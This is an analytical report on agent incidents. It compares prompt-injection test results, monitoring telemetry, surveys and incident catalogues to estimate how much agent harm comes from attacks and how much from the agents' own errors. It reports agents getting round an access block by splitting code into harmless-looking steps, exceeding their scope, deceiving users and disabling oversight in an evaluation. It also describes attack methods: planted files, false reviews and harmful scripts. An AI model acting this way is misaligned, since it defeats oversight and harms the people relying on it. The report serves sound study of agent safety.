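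None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a comparable mode called Auto-review, in which 5.83% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. With these checks switched off, the rates were 0.09% on average for the Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The zero rate in auto mode is therefore mostly due to the Claude models themselves, which resisted nearly every attack without it. Auto-review had more attacks to stop in this test, and it lowered the success rate by more percentage points than auto mode did.

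The comparison between the companies has several weaknesses. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, and it is hard to know which company's newer models this favoured. It also connected both products to a browser through its own software, which left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

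Some risk also remains when no attack succeeds in testing. If all 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate could be up to about 0.4% at the usual 95% confidence level. But the ten runs of each scenario are partly repeats. If each of the 72 scenarios is counted only once, as many as 4% of similar scenarios could contain a working attack.

Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the set. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode with an attack that wasn't in the set. A fixed test can compare products under the same conditions and show whether a new version has become weaker against known attacks. It can't establish that no attack works, because real attackers can go beyond the testers' list and keep changing their approach.

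Some testers therefore let the attack vary. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan used an AI attacker trained on many strategies to write injections for 85 recorded agent tasks. This method is closer to what a skilled attacker would do, but it complicates comparisons because Gray Swan had trained the attacker against Claude models. People searching freely for weaknesses also find many. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which attacks succeeded against all 13 models tested, with more than 8,000 successes across 41 scenarios.

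### Attacks that exploit an agent's eagerness to help

The software developer Simon Willison treats accidental damage and prompt injection as two separate risks of coding agents and worries more about injection. The distinction is useful, but some attacks work by provoking the same behaviour that causes accidents.

In Yang and colleagues' test, for example, the user asked the agent to run an altered script without knowing that an attacker controlled it, and most agents ran it. GPT-6 Astra obeyed none of the planted instructions but ran the harmful scripts in 80% to 100% of cases. The user had authorised the agent to run the script, but not to do what the script did. Agents were less likely to run a harmful script when they could read its code. When the code was compiled, which makes it hard for people and models to read, many agents tried to inspect it, failed and ran it anyway.

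In another attack, a background program replaced a file the agent had been using with an apparently damaged copy, and the agent then found instructions for recovering the contents. An agent that followed them was trying to get past a problem, as the PocketOS agent was, but here an attacker had created it. The program afterwards restored the original file, so anyone who later searched the folder would find nothing wrong.

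This kind of attack is hard to classify under the October definition of a control incident, which excludes actions that an attacker directed. If the attacker had only damaged the file and the agent had chosen a destructive repair by itself, the repair could count as a control incident even though an attack triggered it.

An attacker can also make a harmful step look like a normal part of the job. In *Mind the Web*, OpenAI's Operator usually asked the user before posting a comment on a website, but it stopped asking when the planted text presented the whole job as one continuous operation. Yang and colleagues found that agents often refused to send secrets by email or to an outside link, but put them in a shared folder or calendar entry that an unauthorised colleague could read when given a work-related excuse. A careless employee might make the same mistake with no attacker involved.

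Some attacks exploit an agent's caution. In *Voluntary Servitude* (2026), a user asked DeepSeek V4 Flash to recommend a reliable history guide. The attacker had planted a false review that accused one guide service of abandoning a family during a medical emergency and recommended a rival. The model took account of the accused service's overwhelmingly positive older reviews, but it gave more weight to the recent complaints and recommended the rival as the prudent choice. Its reasoning reads like a sensible response to a safety warning, so an investigator would have to learn that the review was false before suspecting an attack.

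The attacker may be the user who gives the agent its task. *The Agent in the Middle* (2026) examines 44 vulnerabilities in 12 web applications and finds that current agents offer limited protection against users who try to exploit them. An agent may even fill in steps that the user left out. The trace of such an attack can contain only ordinary business operations that an authorised user requested, with no hostile web page or stolen password for an investigator to find.

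## How often do running agents misbehave, according to telemetry and surveys?

Evidence about how often agents misbehave in everyday use comes mainly from telemetry (activity records that software collects automatically) and from surveys of people who manage computer security. Neither has produced a reliable rate. Published figures range from less than 0.01% of coding traces at OpenAI to 95% of companies in a survey by the security firm Trellix, largely because they count different things. The organisations that published these figures rarely separated accidents from attacks, so the figures are even less useful for identifying causes.

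### Codenotary's 210,000 daily flags

In June 2026, the software company Codenotary announced that its product AgentMon was monitoring more than 3 million agent interactions a day for its customers. A monitor is software, often another AI model, that reviews an agent's actions and flags or blocks some of them. AgentMon flagged about 7% of the interactions, or roughly 210,000 a day, as security, compliance or operational anomalies. Codenotary said most of these came from unsafe or unexpected AI behaviour inside legitimate workflows rather than from traditional malware or external attacks.

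Codenotary's claim bears on how anomalies divide between accidents and attacks, but outsiders can't check it. The announcement gave no exact share, so "most" could mean 51% or 99%. It also left out the detection rules, the monitor's error rates and the method of assigning causes. It didn't define "interaction", which could mean a single tool call or a whole exchange with a user.

The flagged events Codenotary listed ranged from exposed passwords and attempts to exceed approved limits to runaway loops, repeated retries and heavy token use. An agent stuck in a loop could therefore set off hundreds of flags in an afternoon, while an agent that deleted a database might set off one.

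The list also included signs of prompt injection, but it is unclear how Codenotary classified successful injections. The agent would have been using its own valid permissions, so AgentMon could have recorded the result as unexpected AI behaviour.

*Codenotary AgentMon Measures the Risk of Ungoverned AI Runtime Behavior*, a brief from the IT research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), repeats the figures. The brief attributes them to Codenotary's announcement, in which EMA's president praised the telemetry, so it is not independent confirmation. EMA also carried out one of the surveys discussed below, for a different security vendor.

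By July, AgentMon was handling more than 5 million interactions a day (Salivio, 2026, *Codenotary launches AgentMon 3 for AI agent security*). If the flag rate had stayed at June's 7%, that would mean about 350,000 flags a day, with the increase due entirely to the greater volume of work.

### Why a flag rate is not a misbehaviour rate

When harmful events are rare, even a fairly accurate monitor can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose that 300 of 3 million daily interactions are harmful, and that a monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would raise 270 correct flags and 149,985 false ones, so about one flag in 556 would be correct. The monitor would flag about 5% of interactions, although only 0.01% were harmful. At one minute per flag, checking a day's flags would take about 2,500 hours.

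The number of flags in this example depends almost entirely on the false positive rate, the share of acceptable actions that a monitor wrongly flags. If no interaction were harmful, the monitor would still raise 150,000 flags. If harm became ten times as common, the number would rise by only 1.5%. Lowering the false positive rate from 5% to 1% would cut the number by about 80%, even if the agents behaved exactly as before.

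The same arithmetic can be run backwards. If *f* is the share of interactions flagged, *c* the share of harmful interactions that the monitor catches and *e* its false positive rate, then the share that is really harmful, *p*, is:

*p* = (*f* − *e*) / (*c* − *e*)

The table applies this formula to a flag rate of 7%, assuming the monitor catches 90% of harmful interactions. The false positive rates are hypothetical because Codenotary's actual rate is unknown.

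| Assumed false positive rate | Harmful share of interactions | Harmful interactions per day, out of 3 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.8% | about 233,000 |
| 3% | 4.6% | about 138,000 |
| 5% | 2.4% | about 71,000 |
| 6.9% | 0.12% | about 3,600 |
| 7% | 0% | 0 |

With a flag rate of 7%, the rate of harm could thus be almost anything up to about 8%, or higher if the monitor misses more than a tenth of harmful cases. A flag can also be accurate without indicating harm, as when an agent retries 40 times because a website is slow.

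False alarms can also distort the apparent causes of harm. Suppose that attackers caused half of the 300 harmful interactions in the example, and that the monitor caught 135 of those attacks. If it filed every false alarm under "unexpected behaviour", that category would contain 99.9% of all flags. An oversensitive injection detector would instead make attacks look too common. The fact that most flags do not come from attacks is therefore weak evidence about the causes of harm unless someone has checked a sample of the flags.

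### OpenAI's internal coding agents

OpenAI found much lower numbers when it monitored the coding agents its employees use. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor used GPT-5.4 Thinking to review each session after it ended. It checked the agent's tool calls and written reasoning for conduct that conflicted with the user's intent or the company's rules, and passed suspicious cases to people.

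Over five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of traces. No real conversation reached the highest severity level. About 1,000 conversations reached a moderate level, and many came from tests by OpenAI staff.

OpenAI's moderate alerts amount to fewer than one in 10,000 traces, compared with Codenotary's seven flags per 100 interactions. Different thresholds probably explain much of this gap, because OpenAI's count starts at moderate severity, whereas Codenotary's includes things like heavy token use. The difference in units can't explain it, because a trace usually contains many interactions and so has more chances to set off an alert. The two companies' agents also did different work under different rules, so the figures don't show that OpenAI's agents behaved better.

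OpenAI's zero also has a narrow meaning, because the company reserved the top level for rare and serious misconduct such as coherent scheming, in which a model works covertly towards a goal of its own. A deletion like the one at PocketOS might not have reached that level.

OpenAI also could not confidently measure the monitor's false negative rate, the share of unacceptable actions that it missed. IT Brief UK reports that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, along with others they hadn't reported. This suggests that the monitor catches misbehaviour that people notice, but it is weaker evidence about subtle misbehaviour, which both the employees and the monitor could have missed.

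The cases OpenAI described resembled overeager actions. One agent met an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways round it, including splitting suspicious code into smaller steps that looked harmless, before it switched to a permitted method. OpenAI found that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged this, and rewriting them made such incidents less frequent but did not end them. The company saw no sign of motives beyond the assigned task. However, these results can't show how errors compare with attacks in general, because agents working inside one company probably read less text from strangers than agents that browse the web or answer customers' emails.

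In later incidents, detection depended heavily on which activity the monitors covered. In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily took an internal model offline to build new safeguards after serious problems with the model's behaviour, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*. The Hugging Face incident of the same month began in internal evaluations where OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*. In September, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, and a newer monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

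OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's newer system, which has several layers of review. The first layer consists of small classifiers that read the model's internal activity. OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the traffic that these classifiers did not flag to the next layer, Diario TI reports. This random sample makes it possible to estimate what the first layer misses. For example, if the reviewers found three real problems in the 5%, all the unflagged traffic would probably contain about 60, although an estimate based on three cases would be rough. The estimate would also leave out any problems the reviewers missed.

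### What the surveys counted

Surveys cover many more companies than telemetry does, but they record only what people notice, remember and are willing to report. Security vendors paid for most of the recent ones. Salt Security, which sells protection for software interfaces, published *AI and API Security Trends 2026 (H2)* (2026), and ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* gives that report's sample size. EMA ran a survey for Cequence Security, another vendor, which announced the results in *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026).

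The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit organisation, conducted one survey for Token Security, described in its *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), and another for Zenity, described in its *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). Each sponsor financed its survey and helped to write the questions, while CSA analysed the answers. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* covers a larger survey from the security company Illumio.

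| Survey | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt Security | More than 380 security and technology professionals | A confirmed or suspected agent action that the organisation did not intend, expect or explicitly authorise, in the past year | 49.8% |
| EMA for Cequence | 202 IT and security decision-makers | An agent action outside its intended scope or authorised access | 65% |
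| CSA for Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | At least one incident related to AI agents in the past year | 65% |
| CSA for Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals | Agents that exceeded their intended permissions | 53% |
| Illumio | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | At least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year | About 75% |

None of these headline figures separates accidents from attacks. Whether an outsider tricked an agent into emailing a customer list or the agent sent it by mistake, the company could truthfully report an action that it "did not intend", an action outside the agent's scope and an AI-related security issue.

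Salt Security asked companies that had confirmed or suspected an unintended action what had happened, rather than why. Of these companies, 53.9% reported an external call or transaction, 41.9% reported changed or deleted data, and 32.5% reported access to data that the agent should not have had. These are about 27%, 21% and 16% of all respondents.

Salt Security also analysed customer traffic and found attacks on agent-connected interfaces in 26.3% of the environments it studied. This is evidence of attempted attacks, but it doesn't show how often an agent did what the attackers wanted. In the same results, the company attributed a growing share of all attack attempts to "rogue agents" that use valid credentials. Its attack statistics could therefore include agents that misbehaved without any attacker involved.

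### Two surveys with the same 65%

EMA's 65% and the CSA's 65% measure different things. In EMA's survey, 29% of all respondents reported a measurable impact, such as lost money or exposed data, and 36% reported a near miss that was caught before it did material damage. So more than half of the companies in EMA's 65% avoided material harm. In the CSA's survey for Token Security, every reported incident had a material effect on the business (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Data exposure was the most common effect, at 61%, followed by operational disruption at 43% and financial loss at 35%. Either the CSA's respondents took "incident" to mean something more serious than an agent acting outside its scope, or the two groups judged harm very differently.

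EMA's 29% and 36% appear to be shares of the whole sample, since they add up to 65% and TechInformed reports both that way. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) and IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* instead give the 29% as a share of the affected companies, which would mean that only 19% of all respondents suffered an impact.

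EMA's report also attributed the incidents to agents having more access than they need, which it called the "direct mechanism" behind the 65%. Excess access lets an agent do more damage, as the PocketOS case showed, but survey totals can't establish that it caused these incidents. A first step would be to check whether the third of companies that gave agents only the access they needed reported fewer incidents than the other two-thirds.

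Small changes in how answers are counted can greatly change a survey's results. In the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) survey for Zenity, 53% of organisations reported agents exceeding their permissions, and 8% said their agents never did. Zenity's chief executive used the 8% figure to say that violations were routine for nine in ten organisations, according to the CSA. That claim counts every organisation that didn't answer "never" as having had a violation, but some may not have known whether they had.

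Questions that include suspicions tend to produce high figures too. In a survey of 750 technology executives for the software company Gravitee, 88% had experienced or suspected a security or privacy breach involving an agent, according to DIGIT. Akeyless' *Two-Thirds of Enterprises Suspect AI Agents Have Already Accessed Unauthorized Data* (2026) reports that 67% of 400 IT and security leaders suspected their agents of reaching data beyond their scope. A suspicion may be well founded, particularly where logs are poor, but it isn't a confirmed event. The surveys' samples and questions both differ, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 49.8% and 88% comes from wording.

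Even if both samples were random, the 65% from EMA's 202 respondents would have a margin of error of nearly 7 percentage points either way, and the CSA's 65% would have one of nearly 5. Neither margin accounts for the possibility that companies with agent problems are more willing to answer questions about them. The companies in EMA's sample also all had at least 1,000 employees, and 71% had their headquarters in North America, TechInformed reports. Some were still evaluating agents and might have had few in use.

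### From companies to agents

A survey that counts companies with at least one event can give a high percentage even if each agent rarely misbehaves. If each agent had a 1% chance per year of taking an out-of-scope action that the company noticed, about 10% of companies with ten agents would report one, and about 63% of companies with a hundred agents would. This calculation assumes agents fail independently, which is unlikely when they share a model and a configuration, but it shows why companies with many agents should expect to report at least one event.

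The EMA survey allows a rough calculation in the other direction. SecureWorld reports that 43% of the survey's respondents ran six to 20 agents, and nearly 40% ran more than 20. If a company with 20 agents has a 65% chance of at least one event in a year, each agent has about a 5% chance. If each agent carried out 1,000 tasks that year, roughly one task in 19,000 would go noticeably wrong. The number of tasks is invented, and EMA's figure may not refer to a single year, but the example shows that "65% of companies" and "fewer than one trace in 10,000" could both be true of similar agents.

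The surveys may also miss many events because companies don't record everything their agents do. Few companies could meet the logging standard in *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), which tested agents on harmless requests and required logs of every route an out-of-scope action could take, because an action missing from the logs would also be missing from the results.

### How quickly companies notice

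Respondents are less confident in their monitoring when the questions are more specific. Help Net Security reports that 84% of respondents in Illumio's survey said they could see how AI systems reach data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. In EMA's survey, 46% could not easily produce a complete record of one agent's actions over the previous 30 days.

Survey answers about a real event are also less encouraging than answers about general practice. The security vendor Delinea found that about 51% of organisations checked AI access against policy in real time, but fewer than one in five had detected their most recent case of out-of-scope access as it happened (Help Net Security, *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*, 2026). Both results can be accurate, because a company may check some tools in real time and leave others unmonitored.

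Surveys suggest that many organisations cannot quickly stop a misbehaving agent. In EMA's survey, 32% of respondents said they could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, while 55% needed hours and manual work. Another 8% would notice the action only at a scheduled review, and 4% only after it had done measurable damage, according to SecureWorld. Seven of the 202 organisations most often learned of such behaviour from a customer or partner, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Only 17.5% of Salt Security's respondents could automatically stop an agent that began behaving unexpectedly. In the CSA survey for Token Security, 11% automatically blocked actions that exceeded an agent's scope, while 38% required human approval and 24% required a log entry.

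Estimates of how long companies take to detect and respond to incidents vary with the kind of event. Respondents to the Trellix survey needed about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond, according to Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026), but these incidents included misconduct by people. Akeyless reported an average of 14 hours to detect a compromised agent and nearly a week to contain and repair the damage. A compromised agent suggests an attack, so this figure is weak evidence of how long companies take to notice an agent's own mistakes.

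Even with a better questionnaire, poor records would make it hard to learn about causes. Only 12.5% of Salt Security's respondents could consistently trace all their agents' actions from the first instruction, through the tools, to the outcome. The rest may be unable to tell why an agent acted as it did, even when they know what it did.

### An earlier survey

SailPoint, which sells software for managing access, published a survey of 353 respondents in 2025, when fewer companies had much experience of agents. *AI agents* (2025) reports that 80% of companies had seen their agents take unintended actions. SailPoint got this figure by subtracting the 20% of respondents who answered that their agents had never done so. The survey was broadly worded, so the 80% could include people who had seen nothing worse than an agent using the internet, which was one of the listed actions.

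In the chart of answers, 23% of respondents reported that an agent had revealed access credentials. SailPoint wrote in the accompanying text that agents had been "coaxed" into revealing them, which suggests an attacker, but the answer in the chart doesn't mention coaxing. Another answer combined ordering something with being "phished", or deceived by a fraudulent message, so it would have counted both an agent that bought the wrong part by itself and one that fell for a fraud.

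### Gartner's 80% forecast

In February 2025, the research firm Gartner forecast that through 2026 at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions would result from internal violations of company policy rather than malicious attacks. Palo Alto Networks' *Gartner Market Guide* reproduces the forecast with Gartner's notice that its publications are opinions and not statements of fact. Gartner analyst Craig Porter repeated the 80% figure at a conference in 2026, according to TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*.

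The "internal violations" in Gartner's forecast cover oversharing of information, unacceptable use and "misguided AI behavior". Employees can commit the first two without an agent doing anything wrong, for example by pasting a confidential contract into a chatbot or using a forbidden AI tool. The forecast therefore does not mean that agents acting on their own cause 80% of anomalies.

Gartner's forecast would be correct whether employees caused 70 of 100 unauthorised transactions and agents' own errors caused 10, or the reverse, with attackers causing the other 20 in both cases. In the first case, attackers would have caused twice as many as agents' errors. A company would need to know which case it faced to choose between staff training, tighter permissions for agents and defences against prompt injection.

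Trellix's survey separated incidents caused by people from those caused by AI systems. Among 587 companies that had an insider incident, careless or accidental actions by employees and other trusted users made up 43% of incidents on average, deliberate abuse by the same people 29%, and AI or autonomous systems 28%, Help Net Security reports. At 95% of the companies surveyed, at least one insider incident was linked to an AI system, but people caused most of the incidents. The 28% could include incidents in which an outsider had manipulated the agent, so it can't be read as a rate of agent error.

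## What do collections of reported incidents show about the share caused by attackers?

Collections of reported incidents look more promising than surveys because their compilers can record whether an attacker was involved in each case, but the collections' results differ widely. In one catalogue from 2026, 86% of the incidents that caused harm in real use had no attacker. In another, the figure is between 42% and 62%, depending on which systems count as agents. Several well-known collections were not meant to include attacks, so they can't give a share.

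### Two catalogues that record attackers

Wang, Alam and colleagues (*Replication of Agentic Security Events*, 2026) collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. They used AI agents to search the web for reports and check each one against the most detailed source available, such as a company's own account. These checks led to corrections in 76 records and found two that conflicted with their sources. In one of the two, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

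The researchers kept 199 incidents in which an action the agent chose had caused the harm. Of the 72 that did harm in real use, 62 (86%) had no attacker, and only two of the other ten were prompt injections. In demonstrations by security researchers, 88 of 89 cases had an attacker. Across all 199 incidents, 90 (45%) had no attacker, so mixing demonstrations with real harm roughly halves the share without one.

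The 86% figure depends partly on how the researchers labelled and grouped the cases. Two AI models labelled each incident, and a third settled their disagreements. When the third model relabelled the 72 real-use cases without seeing the earlier labels, its labels matched them on whether an attacker was present in 66 cases. If the other six were all attacks mislabelled as accidents, the share without an attacker would fall to 78%. The researchers also put ten attack campaigns from threat reports in a separate group. Adding them to the 72 would lower the share to 76%, even with each campaign counted only once. The researchers also excluded incidents caused by an agent's malicious owner, which removed only hostile cases.

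Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, found a more even split. Their registry has 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. One person labelled the records and a second reviewed every label. The registry separates real harm from demonstrations, and it uses "safety failure" for an event that no adversary triggered. The share of safety failures depends on which records are counted:

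| Records counted | Records with real harm | Safety failures among them |
|---|---|---|
| All records | 184 | 87 (47%) |
| Only those in which the agent itself acted | 124 | 77 (62%) |
| Only those in which the agent acted and used generative AI | 81 | 34 (42%) |

The drop from 62% to 42% comes entirely from leaving out 43 safety failures of systems without generative AI, mainly cases where physical machines misjudged their surroundings. The 42% figure covers the systems most like the language-model agents that Wang and colleagues studied, but it is still less than half their figure.

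This gap may be partly due to the registry starting three years earlier, since Wang and colleagues found that most of the recent growth came from incidents without an adversary. Wang and colleagues also counted only incidents in which the agent's own choice caused the harm, which may have excluded some attacks that the registry includes. It is unclear how much each difference matters. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents and warn that their counts depend on who publishes.

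### Cyera's 188 cases

The data security company Cyera published a larger study in May 2026. Halamish and Tokarev started with 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, drawn from incident databases, safety research, the security press and practitioners' reports. They cleaned and grouped the records using a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7, then reviewed them manually, which left 344 verified cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, according to the study, an autonomous AI system directly harmed a company's live production systems with no attacker involved.

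If the cases were sorted correctly, at least 55% of the incidents (188 of 344) had no attacker, and the true share could be anything up to 100%. Halamish and Tokarev did not say that the other 156 cases were attacks. A case had to meet several conditions to be among the 188, and the others could have failed any of them. For example, a case in which an agent exposed a password on a developer's laptop might have been left out because it did not harm a production system, even if nobody had attacked the agent.

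MrsBotatoPotato, writing as one of the same research team in *I Asked an AI Agent to Help*, describes the split differently. In this account, AI systems caused real organisational harm in all 344 cases, and 188 of them "hit production". On that reading, the 188 differ from the rest in where the damage occurred. The team may also have removed attacks before counting the 344, in which case the study can't compare accidents with attacks.

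The published categories don't settle the matter. Halamish and Tokarev list 59 cases of poor access control or bypassed safeguards, 22 of exposed data and 137 of real-world damage. These add up to 218, which is 30 more than 188 and 126 fewer than 344. Some cases may belong to more than one category, but the study doesn't say so. The text and the chart also disagree about the types of real-world damage:

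| Type of damage | Cases in the text | Cases in the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion and code destruction | 65 | 69 |
| Service disruption | 30 | 30 |
| Hidden corruption | 23 | 29 |
| Financial harm | 19 | 10 |
| Total | 137 | 138 |

Deletion is the largest type in both versions, so that finding holds whichever is right. The figures for financial harm are much less reliable because one is almost twice the other. The passage on exposed data also mentions 18 incidents of "data loss", although the category has 22 cases.

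Some of the examples don't clearly involve an agent's action either. In the Sears case, a customer service system exposed records through a publicly accessible database or interface. A person could have caused this by setting up the storage badly, whatever the AI did.

Cyera published a second sample in June. Eisner classed 219 (44%) of 500 randomly chosen cases from the previous three and a half years as examples of the "Helpful Agent Problem", in which an AI system does harm while trying to achieve its goal. These cases involved destruction (64), data leaks (52), unauthorised actions (38), escape from restrictions (36) and deception (29). Eisner does not identify the collection he drew the sample from, so readers cannot tell how widely the 44% applies. He also does not say how many of the other 281 cases were attacks.

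Eisner describes all 219 as publicly reported incidents with a meaningful impact on cybersecurity, but his examples include laboratory work. In one, the testing organisation Apollo Research found that OpenAI's o1 model could disable oversight in an evaluation and then lie about it, though Eisner notes that no production breach occurred. In another, an Alibaba agent called ROME, while still in training, diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. These cases show what agents can do, but they shouldn't count towards the share of accidents among agents in everyday use.

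### METR's catalogue of deliberate overreach

Other collections cover only agents' own misconduct. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, took 18 from its own evaluations and 24 from public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. It believes that most of the 24 public cases occurred in real use. It left out cases from evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour.

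In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR grades each incident on two scales. Overreach measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, for example by breaking out of a restricted environment or using resources it wasn't meant to have. Deception covers what the agent did to avoid detection, such as lying to the user or erasing evidence. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers conduct within the task's bounds, and the highest covers resisting an active investigation or a shutdown attempt. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the incidents within each tier.

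Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. This conclusion applies only to incidents that somebody found. An agent that successfully hid its actions would probably not be in the catalogue.

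The number of incidents from each developer mostly reflects what the developers publish. Anthropic's system cards, the documents that accompany its new models, supplied 21 of the 44 incidents. METR selected its own 18 cases because they seemed the most interesting, after finding more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that companies participating in the wider risk assessment, which includes these incidents, could withdraw silently or redact non-public information. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR urged companies after that incident to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

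### The Loss of Control Observatory

The Loss of Control Observatory looks for misbehaving AI systems in posts on the social network X. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs it with money from UK AISI. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how the prototype worked between October 2025 and March 2026.

The researchers first collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI along with words suggesting deception, disobedience or alarm, and that included an image or a link to a conversation. A cheap language model reduced these to 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for evidence of covert scheming or related behaviour, such as ignoring an instruction. It gave 895 posts a score of at least 5, and merging duplicates left 698 incidents. The scoring rules gave very low marks to mundane errors, users' misuse and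 jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into breaking its rules, so the count can't be used to compare accidents with attacks.

About three-quarters of the 698 incidents scored 5. A score of 5 meant that a post had clear evidence that looked more like scheming-related behaviour than an ordinary error, but the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or the post's credibility was in some doubt. In a test on 52 posts, the model's scores matched the human consensus slightly better than two human reviewers matched each other. This agreement supports the scoring, but it doesn't show that the posts were authentic, because a fake screenshot could fool both the model and the reviewers.

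Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first screening increased only 1.7-fold over the same period, so growing discussion of the subject doesn't fully explain the rise in incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say the rise could reflect more capable models, wider use of agents or changes in what people report.

Later counts suggest that the increase wasn't steady. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly double the number in June. July's count was therefore probably close to those of February and March, and June's was well below them. The total for 2026 had passed 1,600 by August, according to Eastern Eye (2026).

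The OECD page also shows how collections can count the same events twice. It is an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, which turned a news story about hundreds of incidents into a single new record. Anyone combining the monitor's data with the observatory's would need to notice this.

### Disagreement about who counts as an attacker

Researchers may disagree about whether the same event had an attacker. Eisner includes the trading agent that sent its holdings to a stranger among his cases without an attacker. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe what appears to be the same transfer and say that the agent was "social-engineered", meaning that someone manipulated it. In their account, the stranger asked for 4 SOL, a small amount of cryptocurrency, and the agent sent tokens worth about $270,000.

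Both descriptions are defensible. The stranger may have made a manipulative request, but the agent sent far more than the stranger had asked for. In a collection of 72 incidents, classifying one such case differently changes the attackers' share by 1.4 percentage points. A collection could avoid the choice by recording the request and the excessive payment as separate events with separate causes.

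### An older review of 169 incidents

Attackers were involved in a small share of reported AI incidents even before language-model agents existed. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports that In-Q-Tel and the law firm BNH.AI reviewed 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021. They classed 95% as unintentional, meaning that no attacker was involved, which leaves about eight intentional cases. The review's categories included discrimination and outdated data, so it provides little evidence about agents that can delete files or spend money.

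More recent data on AI of all kinds suggest the opposite. An MIT tracker uses a language model to classify reports in the AI Incident Database. In its results, the share of incidents that someone caused intentionally rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Systems that generate images, video or voices now account for about half of the reported incidents. But a criminal who fakes a voice is using an AI system against someone else rather than attacking an agent. The rise is therefore weak evidence about the causes of agents' anomalies, though it shows that the mix of incidents can change quickly when people start using AI for something new.

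### Which incidents become public

An incident enters a public collection only if somebody notices it, recognises that an AI system was involved and publishes an account. Accidents and attacks are not equally likely to meet these conditions.

Eastern Eye reports that software developers using AI at work posted most of the observatory's cases for 2026. A developer whose agent wipes a database has a dramatic story and may want to warn others, so there are more public stories about accidents. This makes the share caused by attackers look smaller than it is.

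Companies may keep quiet about attacks to avoid lawsuits, embarrassment or further attacks. This also lowers the apparent share of attacks, but only if companies are more secretive about attacks than about accidents. Laws that require companies to disclose breaches raise the apparent share. According to Kumar and colleagues, the compilers of a public database of security breaches warn that such laws skew its contents.

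Attackers have their own reasons to hide their involvement. If an investigator blames the agent for something an attacker caused, the collection counts an attack as an accident. This can easily happen when the attacker has poisoned the agent's memory or altered one of its tools.

Unnoticed errors, by contrast, make the attackers' share look larger than it is. If an agent invents some figures and nobody notices, nobody reports an incident. Collections that count published demonstrations of attacks alongside real harm also overstate the attackers' share.

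The combined effect can be written as a simple relation:

*observed accidents ÷ observed attacks* = (*actual accidents ÷ actual attacks*) × (*chance that an accident is recorded ÷ chance that an attack is recorded*)

Wang and colleagues catalogued 62 accidents and ten attacks, a ratio of 6.2 to 1. If accidents were 6.2 times as likely as attacks to be recorded, the two would be equally common. If silent errors meant that only one accident in 100 was recorded, compared with one attack in ten, the true ratio would be 62 to 1. Nobody has measured how likely each is to be recorded, so the catalogue is compatible with both scenarios.

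### Why a count is not a rate

Calculating a rate also requires a measure of exposure, such as the number of tasks that agents carried out. Wang and colleagues counted 13 incidents without an adversary in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026, about a sevenfold rise per month. The risk per task stayed roughly the same if agents carried out seven times as many tasks per month in 2026, but fell by almost two-thirds if they carried out 20 times as many.

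Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp increase from December. They attribute the increase to companies letting agents act unattended, which is plausible, but it could also come from more people using agents or more people reporting accidents. Kumar and colleagues point out a similar problem in aviation, where NASA says the voluntary reports it collects can't show how often flight safety problems occur.

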